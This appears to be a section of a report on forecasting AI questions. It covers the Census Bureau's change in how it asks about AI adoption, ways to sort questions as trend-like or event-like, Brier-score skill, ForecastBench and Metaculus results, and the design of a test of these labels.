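The survey's results are hard to compare over time because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Before then it asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). An office that used AI only for bookkeeping might have answered "no" before the change and "yes" after it. Poleg, who charts the survey, dates the change to 17 November and warns against reading the jump in reported AI use as pure growth.

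We can estimate how much of the jump came from the wording. The Federal Reserve's account implies a rate of about 9% on the old question in mid-2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives about 18% on the new question at the end of that year, and reports that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September. At that pace, the old question would have given 9 × √1.68, or 11.7%, at the end of the year, so the new wording accounts for about six of the nine points. This estimate is rough because the old measure might not have kept growing at that pace.

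Since the change, the figures have risen more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. A government working paper covered by the news site TechInformed puts the second quarter at just over 21%. A forecaster can extend this to the end of 2027 in several ways:

| Assumption after the second quarter of 2026 | Share of firms at the end of 2027 |
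| --- | --- |
| The same gain in points per month as from 18% to 21% | 33% |
| The same proportional growth as from 18% to 21% | 38% |
| 68% a year, the pace of the old question | 49% |

The choice between the two records changes the answer by more than ten points, and having many contributors doesn't help with that choice. The new series is also only about as long as the forecast horizon, so an error in the growth rate matters as much as future shocks.

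For nearer dates, firms' own plans help. The working paper compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that later did. In the third quarter of 2023, expected growth was more than 25% and actual growth was 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and 21% then reported using it. Two comparisons are too few to establish how reliable these plans are, but the plans are better evidence about the next six months than a curve through one year of data.

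The forecasting question also has to specify how the share of firms using AI is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The question in the table concerns the unweighted share under the survey's current wording. Without the condition on wording, a decision by the Census Bureau to change its survey question again could be pivotal, since the last change moved the figure by almost as much as a year of growth at the current pace.

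### Counting and weighting

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to count them and go with the majority. This works well for the capex question, which is trend-like on three criteria, while the fourth suggests that the spread may be wide. It fails on the index question, where the criteria split two against two, so there is no majority to decide the label.

Counting criteria also treats related ones as separate evidence. In the GPT-6.1 Astra question, "one company contributes" and "one company decides" are nearly the same fact, but they count as two votes. This double counting doesn't matter when all the criteria agree, but it could decide the label in a closer case.

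Weights can break ties and reduce the influence of overlapping criteria. Each criterion scores +1 if it suggests the question is trend-like and −1 if it suggests the question is event-like. The total is the weighted sum of these scores, and a positive total means the question is trend-like. The table compares equal weights with two invented alternatives, listing the weights in the order contributors, record, pivotal decision, threshold.

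| Question | Equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Heavy weight on the record (1, 4, 1, 1) | Compromise (1, 3, 2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top index score | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Capex of four companies | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | −4 | −7 | −7 |
| Federal statute | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Firms using AI | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Someone persuaded by the evidence for long records might choose the second set of weights. These weights classify the index question well but misclassify the statute and Census questions. They make the statute question look like a trend because 75 years of bill counts outweigh everything else about it, and they make the Census question on firm adoption look like an event because of one change in wording.

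These two errors always occur together because the statute and the Census question have exactly opposite ratings, so with any weights their totals are equal in size and opposite in sign. Both labels are right as long as the record weighs less than the other three criteria combined.

The compromise sorts all five questions well, but this is weak evidence for it because it was chosen to do so. Many other weights, such as (2, 2, 2, 1), would give the same five labels. Choosing between them would take far more questions and an outcome to test the weights against.

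*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a score based on measurements, although it scores how informative questions about AI are, not whether they are trend-like or event-like. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question scored highly only if the expected change was large, so a dramatic but almost impossible event scored low. Nine of the 13 questions the researchers compared in detail scored higher than all ten popular questions from forecasting websites.

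Informative questions aren't necessarily easy to forecast, so the weights for sorting questions would have to come from a different study. That study could follow a similar plan, using forecasters' estimates instead of a simple count of features.

### Letting a pivotal decision override the rest

Under a third rule, a question is event-like whenever one decision could change the answer, whatever the other criteria indicate. The argument is that a single decision can change the outcome however much averaging is involved and however long the record is. The rule works well for the statute question, because although Brookings' table goes back to 1947, no trend in it could show how four Republican senators will vote on an unfinished bill.

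The override wrongly classifies the index question as event-like, because a single launch in December 2027 could decide whether the record reaches 184. A forecaster following the rule would therefore study launch decisions. But in December 2026 nobody knows which company will hold the record a year later or which model it will have ready, so the past growth of the index is a much better guide.

A forecaster can imagine a pivotal decision for almost any question. A president could order data centres to shut down, or an agency could cancel a survey. The rule therefore needs a threshold. For example, it might apply only if learning the decision today would change the forecast by at least ten percentage points.

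| Decision a forecaster might learn today | Effect on the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra by 30 June 2027 | 10% to 100% |
| The president will veto any bill that binds frontier developers | 16% to 3% |
| One leading developer will launch nothing in December 2027 | 50% to perhaps 47% |

With this limit, the override no longer applies to the index question, and the release and the statute remain event-like. The ten-point limit is arbitrary, and it is too high for rare events. News that doubled the probability of a disaster from 2% to 4% would fall below it, although that news might matter more than anything in the table.

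### Process first, wording second

Under the fourth rule, the forecaster uses the first three criteria to label the process in the world as trend-like or event-like, then checks whether the question's threshold, deadline or resolution rules change that label.

This procedure works well for firm adoption. The process is trend-like because many firms are gradually taking up a technology and no single firm matters. The second step identifies the change of wording, which is a fault in the measurement and isn't evidence about what firms are doing. The question keeps its trend-like label, but the forecaster starts from the newer figures and gives a wider interval. Counting and weighting would both have treated the break in the record as a reason to doubt that there is a trend.

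The rule avoids the tie on the index question. The process is trend-like, so the trend still applies, and the threshold's closeness to the projection is a reason to give a probability near 50%.

The weak point is that the answer depends on how the forecaster describes the process behind the statute. If the process is "Congress makes laws", it looks steady, because each Congress from 2011 to 2022 enacted between 283 and 442 public laws. The forecaster could then classify the question as trend-like and expect Congress to pass an AI law along with the others. If the process is "Congress regulates frontier developers", there are no past instances. Choosing a process therefore raises the same reference-class problem as choosing cases.

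It helps to ask whether a substitute would produce the same answer. If one firm drops AI, another firm's adoption adds just as much to the Census figure. If one developer's model disappoints, a rival's can set the index record. But if the frontier bill fails, an unrelated law won't resolve the question, and if OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra, no other model counts. The process should include only things that could substitute for one another under the resolution rules. When the process is defined this narrowly, the statute and the release are both event-like.

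With that restriction, the two-step rule is the best of the four because it keeps a flaw in a question's wording from hiding a real trend. The override with a minimum size is a useful check on the first step. Neither requires a forecaster to make up weights for the criteria.

### How the forecast horizon changes the label

The ratings in the first table apply to one date only. Suppose a company plans to release a model by a certain deadline, and each week has an independent 1% chance of a decision that would change the plan. With *n* weeks left, the probability of at least one such decision before the deadline is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

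| Time left | Chance of at least one plan-changing decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 week | 1% |
| 3 months | 12% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 2 years | 65% |

Two years ahead, the company's present plan is weak evidence, and the question is clearly event-like. A week ahead, the company has probably finished its tests and briefed its customers, so the forecaster can mostly assume that the plan will hold. A pivotal decision is still possible, but it's no longer the main consideration. The real chance of such a decision is also unlikely to be the same every week, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the month it had planned to launch in. There is still no data series to extend, so "nearly settled" describes the question better than "trend-like".

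The index question changes in the opposite direction, from trend-like to event-like as the deadline approaches. Two years before the deadline, uncertainty about the pace of progress is much larger than the few points that any one launch adds, so the forecast should depend mostly on the trend. A week before the deadline, if the record stands at 182 and the threshold is 184, the answer depends on whether some company launches a better model in the next seven days.

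For the statute, Congress's calendar matters more than the number of weeks left. If a bill had passed both chambers by early December 2027, only the president's decision and a possible override would remain. If no bill had passed either chamber by then, the forecaster could put the probability close to zero, and the president's view would hardly matter.

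## Whether the criteria predict forecast accuracy

Labeling a question trend-like or event-like can help a forecaster choose the right method even if it doesn't predict the size of the error. Forecasts of trend-like questions would seem likely to be more accurate, since a long record and many independent contributors should make the answer steadier. This is hard to test because Brier scores depend heavily on which questions people ask.

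### Why raw Brier scores mislead

Suppose an event has a probability *p*, meaning the best probability anyone could give with the information available, and a forecaster states *q*. The score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term (*q* − *p*)² reflects the forecaster's error and is zero when *q* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains even for a perfectly informed forecaster. It is 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance and 0.25 for one with an even chance. A forecaster who gives 15% for an event with a 5% chance has overstated the probability threefold, but their expected score is 0.0575, less than a quarter of the expected score for the best possible forecast of a coin toss.

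Under a normal distribution, a threshold at the forecast mean has an expected score of 0.25, one 1.25 standard deviations away has 0.094, and one 2.5 standard deviations away has 0.006. The threshold criterion, which sorts questions by this distance, therefore predicts raw scores rather well, but only because of arithmetic.

Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a baseline, a simple method that anyone could use:

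skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

Skill is 100% for a perfect forecaster, 0% for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. The baseline in the table is the average chance for the whole set, used as the forecast for every question.

| True chances in the set | Score of a perfectly informed forecaster | Score of the baseline | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
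| 5% for every question | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0% |
| 1% for half, 9% for half | 0.0459 | 0.0475 | 3% |
| 50% for every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 10% for half, 90% for half | 0.09 | 0.25 | 64% |

The forecaster in the last row has nearly twice the raw error of the forecaster in the first row, but is the only one whose knowledge makes much difference.

Real questions vary about as much as these invented ones. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* groups Metaculus questions by category and finds that the crowd's mean Brier score ranges from 0.037 at the 5th percentile of categories to 0.45 at the 95th. The average outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, ranges from 0 to 0.78, so part of the difference in scores probably reflects how often things happen in each category. But a forecaster with correct probabilities never expects a score above 0.25, so the worst categories must also involve mistakes,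 bad luck in a small sample, or both.

Skill is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the baseline. A busy prediction market is much harder to beat than a constant forecast of 50%. Comparing skill on trend-like and event-like questions is fair only if the baseline is about equally good for both.

### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

The best-known results split by question type come from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. Software writes "dataset" questions by filling templates from time series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each of these for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites,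 are usually about whether something will happen, and need one forecast each.

This division looks a lot like the one between trend-like and event-like questions. In the first results, the event-like questions seemed easier, contrary to the obvious guess. In 2024, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on the more event-like market questions (lower is better).

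Part of the gap came from the scoring. If a market question hadn't resolved yet, ForecastBench compared the forecast with the crowd's latest probability, so anyone who agreed with the crowd scored close to zero. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved. It also finds that half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are about right, the expected score on such a question is at most 0.0475. Most dataset questions are about whether a series will end up above a reference value, such as its present level, and this is often close to an even bet.

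*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares the author's own AI forecaster with a proper baseline that uses no AI, on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. The baseline forecast is the market price on market questions and the past frequency for that type of question on dataset questions. The table converts the paper's results back to Brier scores.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions |
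| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| General public, 2024 | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Superforecasters' skill over the public | 23% | 17% |
| Murphy's AI forecaster | 0.139 | 0.026 |
| Past frequency or market price | 0.174 | 0.034 |
| AI forecaster's skill over that baseline | 20% | 23% |

The AI forecaster's raw error on market questions is less than a fifth of its error on dataset questions, but its skill is about the same on both. Similar skill doesn't mean the two types are equally predictable, because skill is measured against a different baseline for each. The market price already reflects the work of many forecasters, so improving on it by 23% is harder than improving on a past frequency by 20%. The 23% improvement is also less certain, since it was not statistically significant with 200 market questions.

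Murphy also found that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in performance. Performance depends more on the question than on the forecaster, so there is a lot of variation that a good label could explain.

### The July 2026 results and the objections

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions. A system from Cassi AI also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Across both question types, its accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

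FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up data and base rates, which suits AI. AI caught up with people first on questions with long records, which fits this view, but the reason may simply be that AI reads tables faster. Comparing AI with people also doesn't show which kind of question is easier to forecast.

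ForecastBench's rankings can't show whether the criteria predict accuracy. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that ForecastBench now adjusts every score for the question's difficulty, so a bad result on a hard question counts less against a forecaster. This is sensible when forecasters answer different questions, but it also removes the differences in difficulty that a trend-like or event-like label is supposed to predict.

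Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, objects to the labels themselves in *Not So Fast*. Two of FRI's examples of market questions were whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says these are really dataset questions, because sports databases and climate records resolve them. That is clearly right for the July question, since a forecaster would start from the temperature series. It is more doubtful for the Messi question, because a database can settle a question without being much help in forecasting it.

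Treating every dataset question as trend-like also misclassifies some event-like ones. One dataset question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. It comes from a Wikipedia table, but the answer depends on whether one rival swims an extraordinary race. ForecastBench labels questions by source, and the four criteria would classify many of them differently.

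Good Judgment also complains that the human scores date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. FRI acknowledges that its comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from that round had appeared by 4 December.

Metaculus has more recent human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points.

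### Copied prices

Participants in ForecastBench's main ranking see the market price as of about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that on 26 of 122 questions the model submitted the exact price it had been given.

In August, Dominus compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The superforecasters and one version of Cassi's system came closest, and both beat the price in tests without the correction. The comparison is slightly harsh because the benchmark uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate (0.077) than the older price that participants saw (0.084).

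FRI also runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

The low raw error on market questions is therefore largely due to the crowd's price. Without that price, the basic models had almost no skill on these questions. A question's difficulty depends partly on the information available to the forecaster, so no criterion based on the question alone can fully capture it.

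Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, where everybody's raw scores are worst. Ranking questions by raw error can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by skill relative to the market.

Most ForecastBench questions are also not about AI. The dataset questions draw on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, and the market questions cover whatever topics attract traders. So even a clear result from ForecastBench would need checking on AI questions.

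### Geopolitics and finance

The researchers Chinmay Karkar and Paras Chopra ran a test by topic. For *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, they took 150 yes/no questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six topics, and put them to four AI models. They ran every question twice, once on its own and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question opened. These are the results for GPT-5:

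| Topic | Correct answers, no news | Brier score, no news | Brier score, with news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geopolitics | 84% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 64% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Entertainment | 52% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Technology | 68% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Finance | 56% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Sports | 52% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 did much better on geopolitics than on finance, where it did slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. If long records made forecasts more accurate, we would expect the opposite, because finance has some of the longest and most detailed records of any subject, while wars and treaties are few and mostly unlike one another.

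Rare events could account for this. The results tables don't give the share of "yes" answers in each topic, but suppose that 4 of the 25 geopolitics questions resolved "yes" and about half of the finance questions did. A forecaster who always gave the topic's base rate would then score 0.13 on geopolitics and 0.25 on finance, almost exactly what GPT-5 scored. The model would have no skill on either topic, and the gap between its two scores would come entirely from *p*(1 − *p*).

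Thresholds close to the forecast are a likely reason for the bad finance scores. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices that then stood near 6,000, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. If the index typically moves 1% a day and five trading days remain, the standard deviation of the total change is √5 ≈ 2.2%. The threshold is 0.8% away, so the probability of "yes" is about 35% and the expected score is 0.23. Decades of prices help to estimate the 1% but are almost no use for predicting the direction of the next five moves.

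The sample is also small. If the squared error typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next, each topic's average has a standard error of 0.04, and the difference between two topics has a standard error of about 0.057. The gap of 0.12 is therefore roughly two standard errors. That would be moderately good evidence if anyone had predicted the gap in advance, but it is weaker here because this is one of the widest gaps among the 15 possible pairs of the six topics.

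Some of the Brier scores may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, the best result of the four models, but its Brier score was 0.40. If all its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the score couldn't have exceeded 0.34. The paper's examples suggest an explanation. One model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with a confidence of 0.85. The first looks like a probability of "yes" and the second like confidence in "no". If the researchers scored both as probabilities of "yes", some of the Brier scores are wrong, perhaps including some of GPT-5's. This problem doesn't affect the share of correct answers, which ranged from 84% to 88% on geopolitics and from 40% to 56% on finance across the four models. The difference between the topics therefore looks real, even if its cause is just the base rate.

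### Slow change over 25 years

A fairer test of long records would use long horizons. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

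Raw scores would be especially misleading here. If a change has a constant 1% chance each year, its probability is 4.9% over 5 years, 9.6% over 10 and 22% over 25. A forecaster who knows the yearly risk exactly would have expected scores of 0.047, 0.086 and 0.173 over those periods, so accuracy appears to get much worse even though the forecaster's knowledge of the risk is the same.

Comparing specialists with generalists on the same questions avoids this problem, because both face the same probabilities. Specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but no better at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage even in shorter forecasts.

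Under the four criteria, both subjects would probably get the same label, because both have long records in which little happens and in both a few governments can change the answer. Yet specialist knowledge improved accuracy in only one of them, a difference that would be hard to predict from the criteria. Specialists' advantage in short-range forecasts on a topic may predict long-range accuracy better than any of the four criteria, but measuring it requires some resolved forecasts.

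### The record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its resolved AI questions in reply to a claim that the crowd's forecasts were near chance. On 64 yes/no questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). The 88 questions that asked for a value or a date were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for every possible threshold in the permitted range. The crowd scored 0.096 on these, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range.

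That gives a skill of 17% on yes/no questions and 44% on the others. This difference doesn't show that AI trends are easier to forecast than AI events, because a question's form doesn't determine whether it is trend-like or event-like, and the two baselines aren't equally good. An even spread puts as much probability on absurd values as on sensible ones, and whoever writes the question chooses the range. The wider the range, the easier the baseline is to beat. A baseline that extended the past trend would have been much harder to beat.

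An even older analysis of the same website's AI questions suggests the opposite. On 16 numeric questions related to the pace or safety of AI, only two answers fell inside the middle half of the predicted range, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the ranges well calibrated, two or fewer would fall there only 0.2% of the time. On yes/no questions, the crowd scored 0.203, which is what its stated probabilities implied. Forecasters seem to have been overconfident about quantities but well calibrated about events.

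The two numeric questions that had good forecasts both asked how many papers on some topic would appear in a year. Such a total has many contributors and no obvious pivotal decision, so these results slightly support the first criterion, though two questions are weak evidence.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews the 38 questions that have resolved from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Three of the four benchmarks were scores on standard tests, which look trend-like because they are measured quantities, though the tests were still fairly new. Forecasters also erred on measured quantities outside AI, but there they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with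 renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are still the best evidence that a rule can predict its own errors, but they don't cover AI.

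Forecasting methods that work in other fields may not work for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The essay considers two explanations: starting from a base rate and adjusting a little may be the wrong method for AI, or all the misses may come from a single mistake about the speed of progress, repeated across many related questions. If the second is right, the record contains much less evidence than the number of failed forecasts suggests.

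### The missing test

None of these studies labelled AI questions using the four criteria before the outcomes were known and then scored the forecasts against a baseline. Such a test is feasible, and it could be designed to avoid the studies' weaknesses.

At least two people should rate each question on each criterion separately, without seeing any forecasts. Where possible, they should give numbers instead of labels: the effective number of contributors, the length of the record divided by the forecast horizon, the number of percentage points by which the most important single decision would move the forecast, and the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the projection. If the raters often disagree, the criteria are too vague to use.

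A test of whether the criteria predict accuracy should have the same people and AI systems answer every question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that Metaculus users choose what to forecast, so trend-like and event-like questions may attract different forecasters. Topic can also confound the comparison, because technology questions tend to be of one type and election questions of the other. The test should therefore include both types within each topic.

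Bosse and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of finding information from the difficulty of judging it. Giving half of the forecasters the same file of evidence would show which kind of difficulty the trend-like or event-like label tracks. No forecaster in either group should see a market price.

**Baselines.** Each question needs a simple baseline that suits it, either an extended trend or a base rate. For example, *metaculus predictions are much better than low information* estimates the base rate for a new question from others in the same category, using only information available on the day the new question opened. Because the two methods differ in quality, the analysis should also report skill against one common baseline, such as forecasts by untrained members of the public.

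**Scores.** Skill measures what forecasters add to a baseline. People who rely on a forecast need to know something else, which is whether its stated uncertainty is honest. A forecaster who states *q* implies an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), and the actual score will on average exceed that by

(*p* − *q*)(1 − 2*q*).

If someone says 10% and the right figure is 30%, their expected Brier score is 0.25, which is 0.16 higher than the 0.09 implied by their forecast. This excess is zero when the forecaster is right about the probability, however uncertain the event. A label that predicted the excess would be very useful, because it would identify overconfident forecasts. For forecasts of quantities, the equivalent measure is the share of answers that fall outside the stated range. ForecastBench can't be used to measure this yet because it has only yes/no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench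 Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. FRI planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

Testing whether forecast accuracy differs between the two labels takes a large sample. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 250 questions under each label, ten times as many as Karkar and Chopra had for each topic. More are needed if the same surprise affects many questions, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of just 0.05, 500 questions give as much information about the average error as 19 independent ones. A surprise that affects both labels equally cancels out of the comparison, but one that mainly affects benchmark scores doesn't. Spreading the questions over several years would probably help more than adding questions to a single year.

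The researchers should use some of the questions to fit the relation between the ratings and the forecast errors, then test it on the rest. They should also check whether the ratings improve predictions of the errors beyond what the forecast horizon and the stated probability provide, since those two are available without extra work.

*Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) tests a similar approach in business forecasting. It uses 21 features of a company's past data, including volatility and the regularity of its patterns, to predict the size of the error in a revenue forecast. For companies not used to fit the model, the features explained up to 63% of the variation in error in some settings and none in others. The study therefore treats predicted difficulty as a warning sign rather than a guarantee. Companies have long, uniform records, so AI questions will probably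 be harder to rate.

A test with one-year questions written in early 2027 could produce results in 2028. It would cover only short horizons, but a label would matter most for forecasts about the 2030s.
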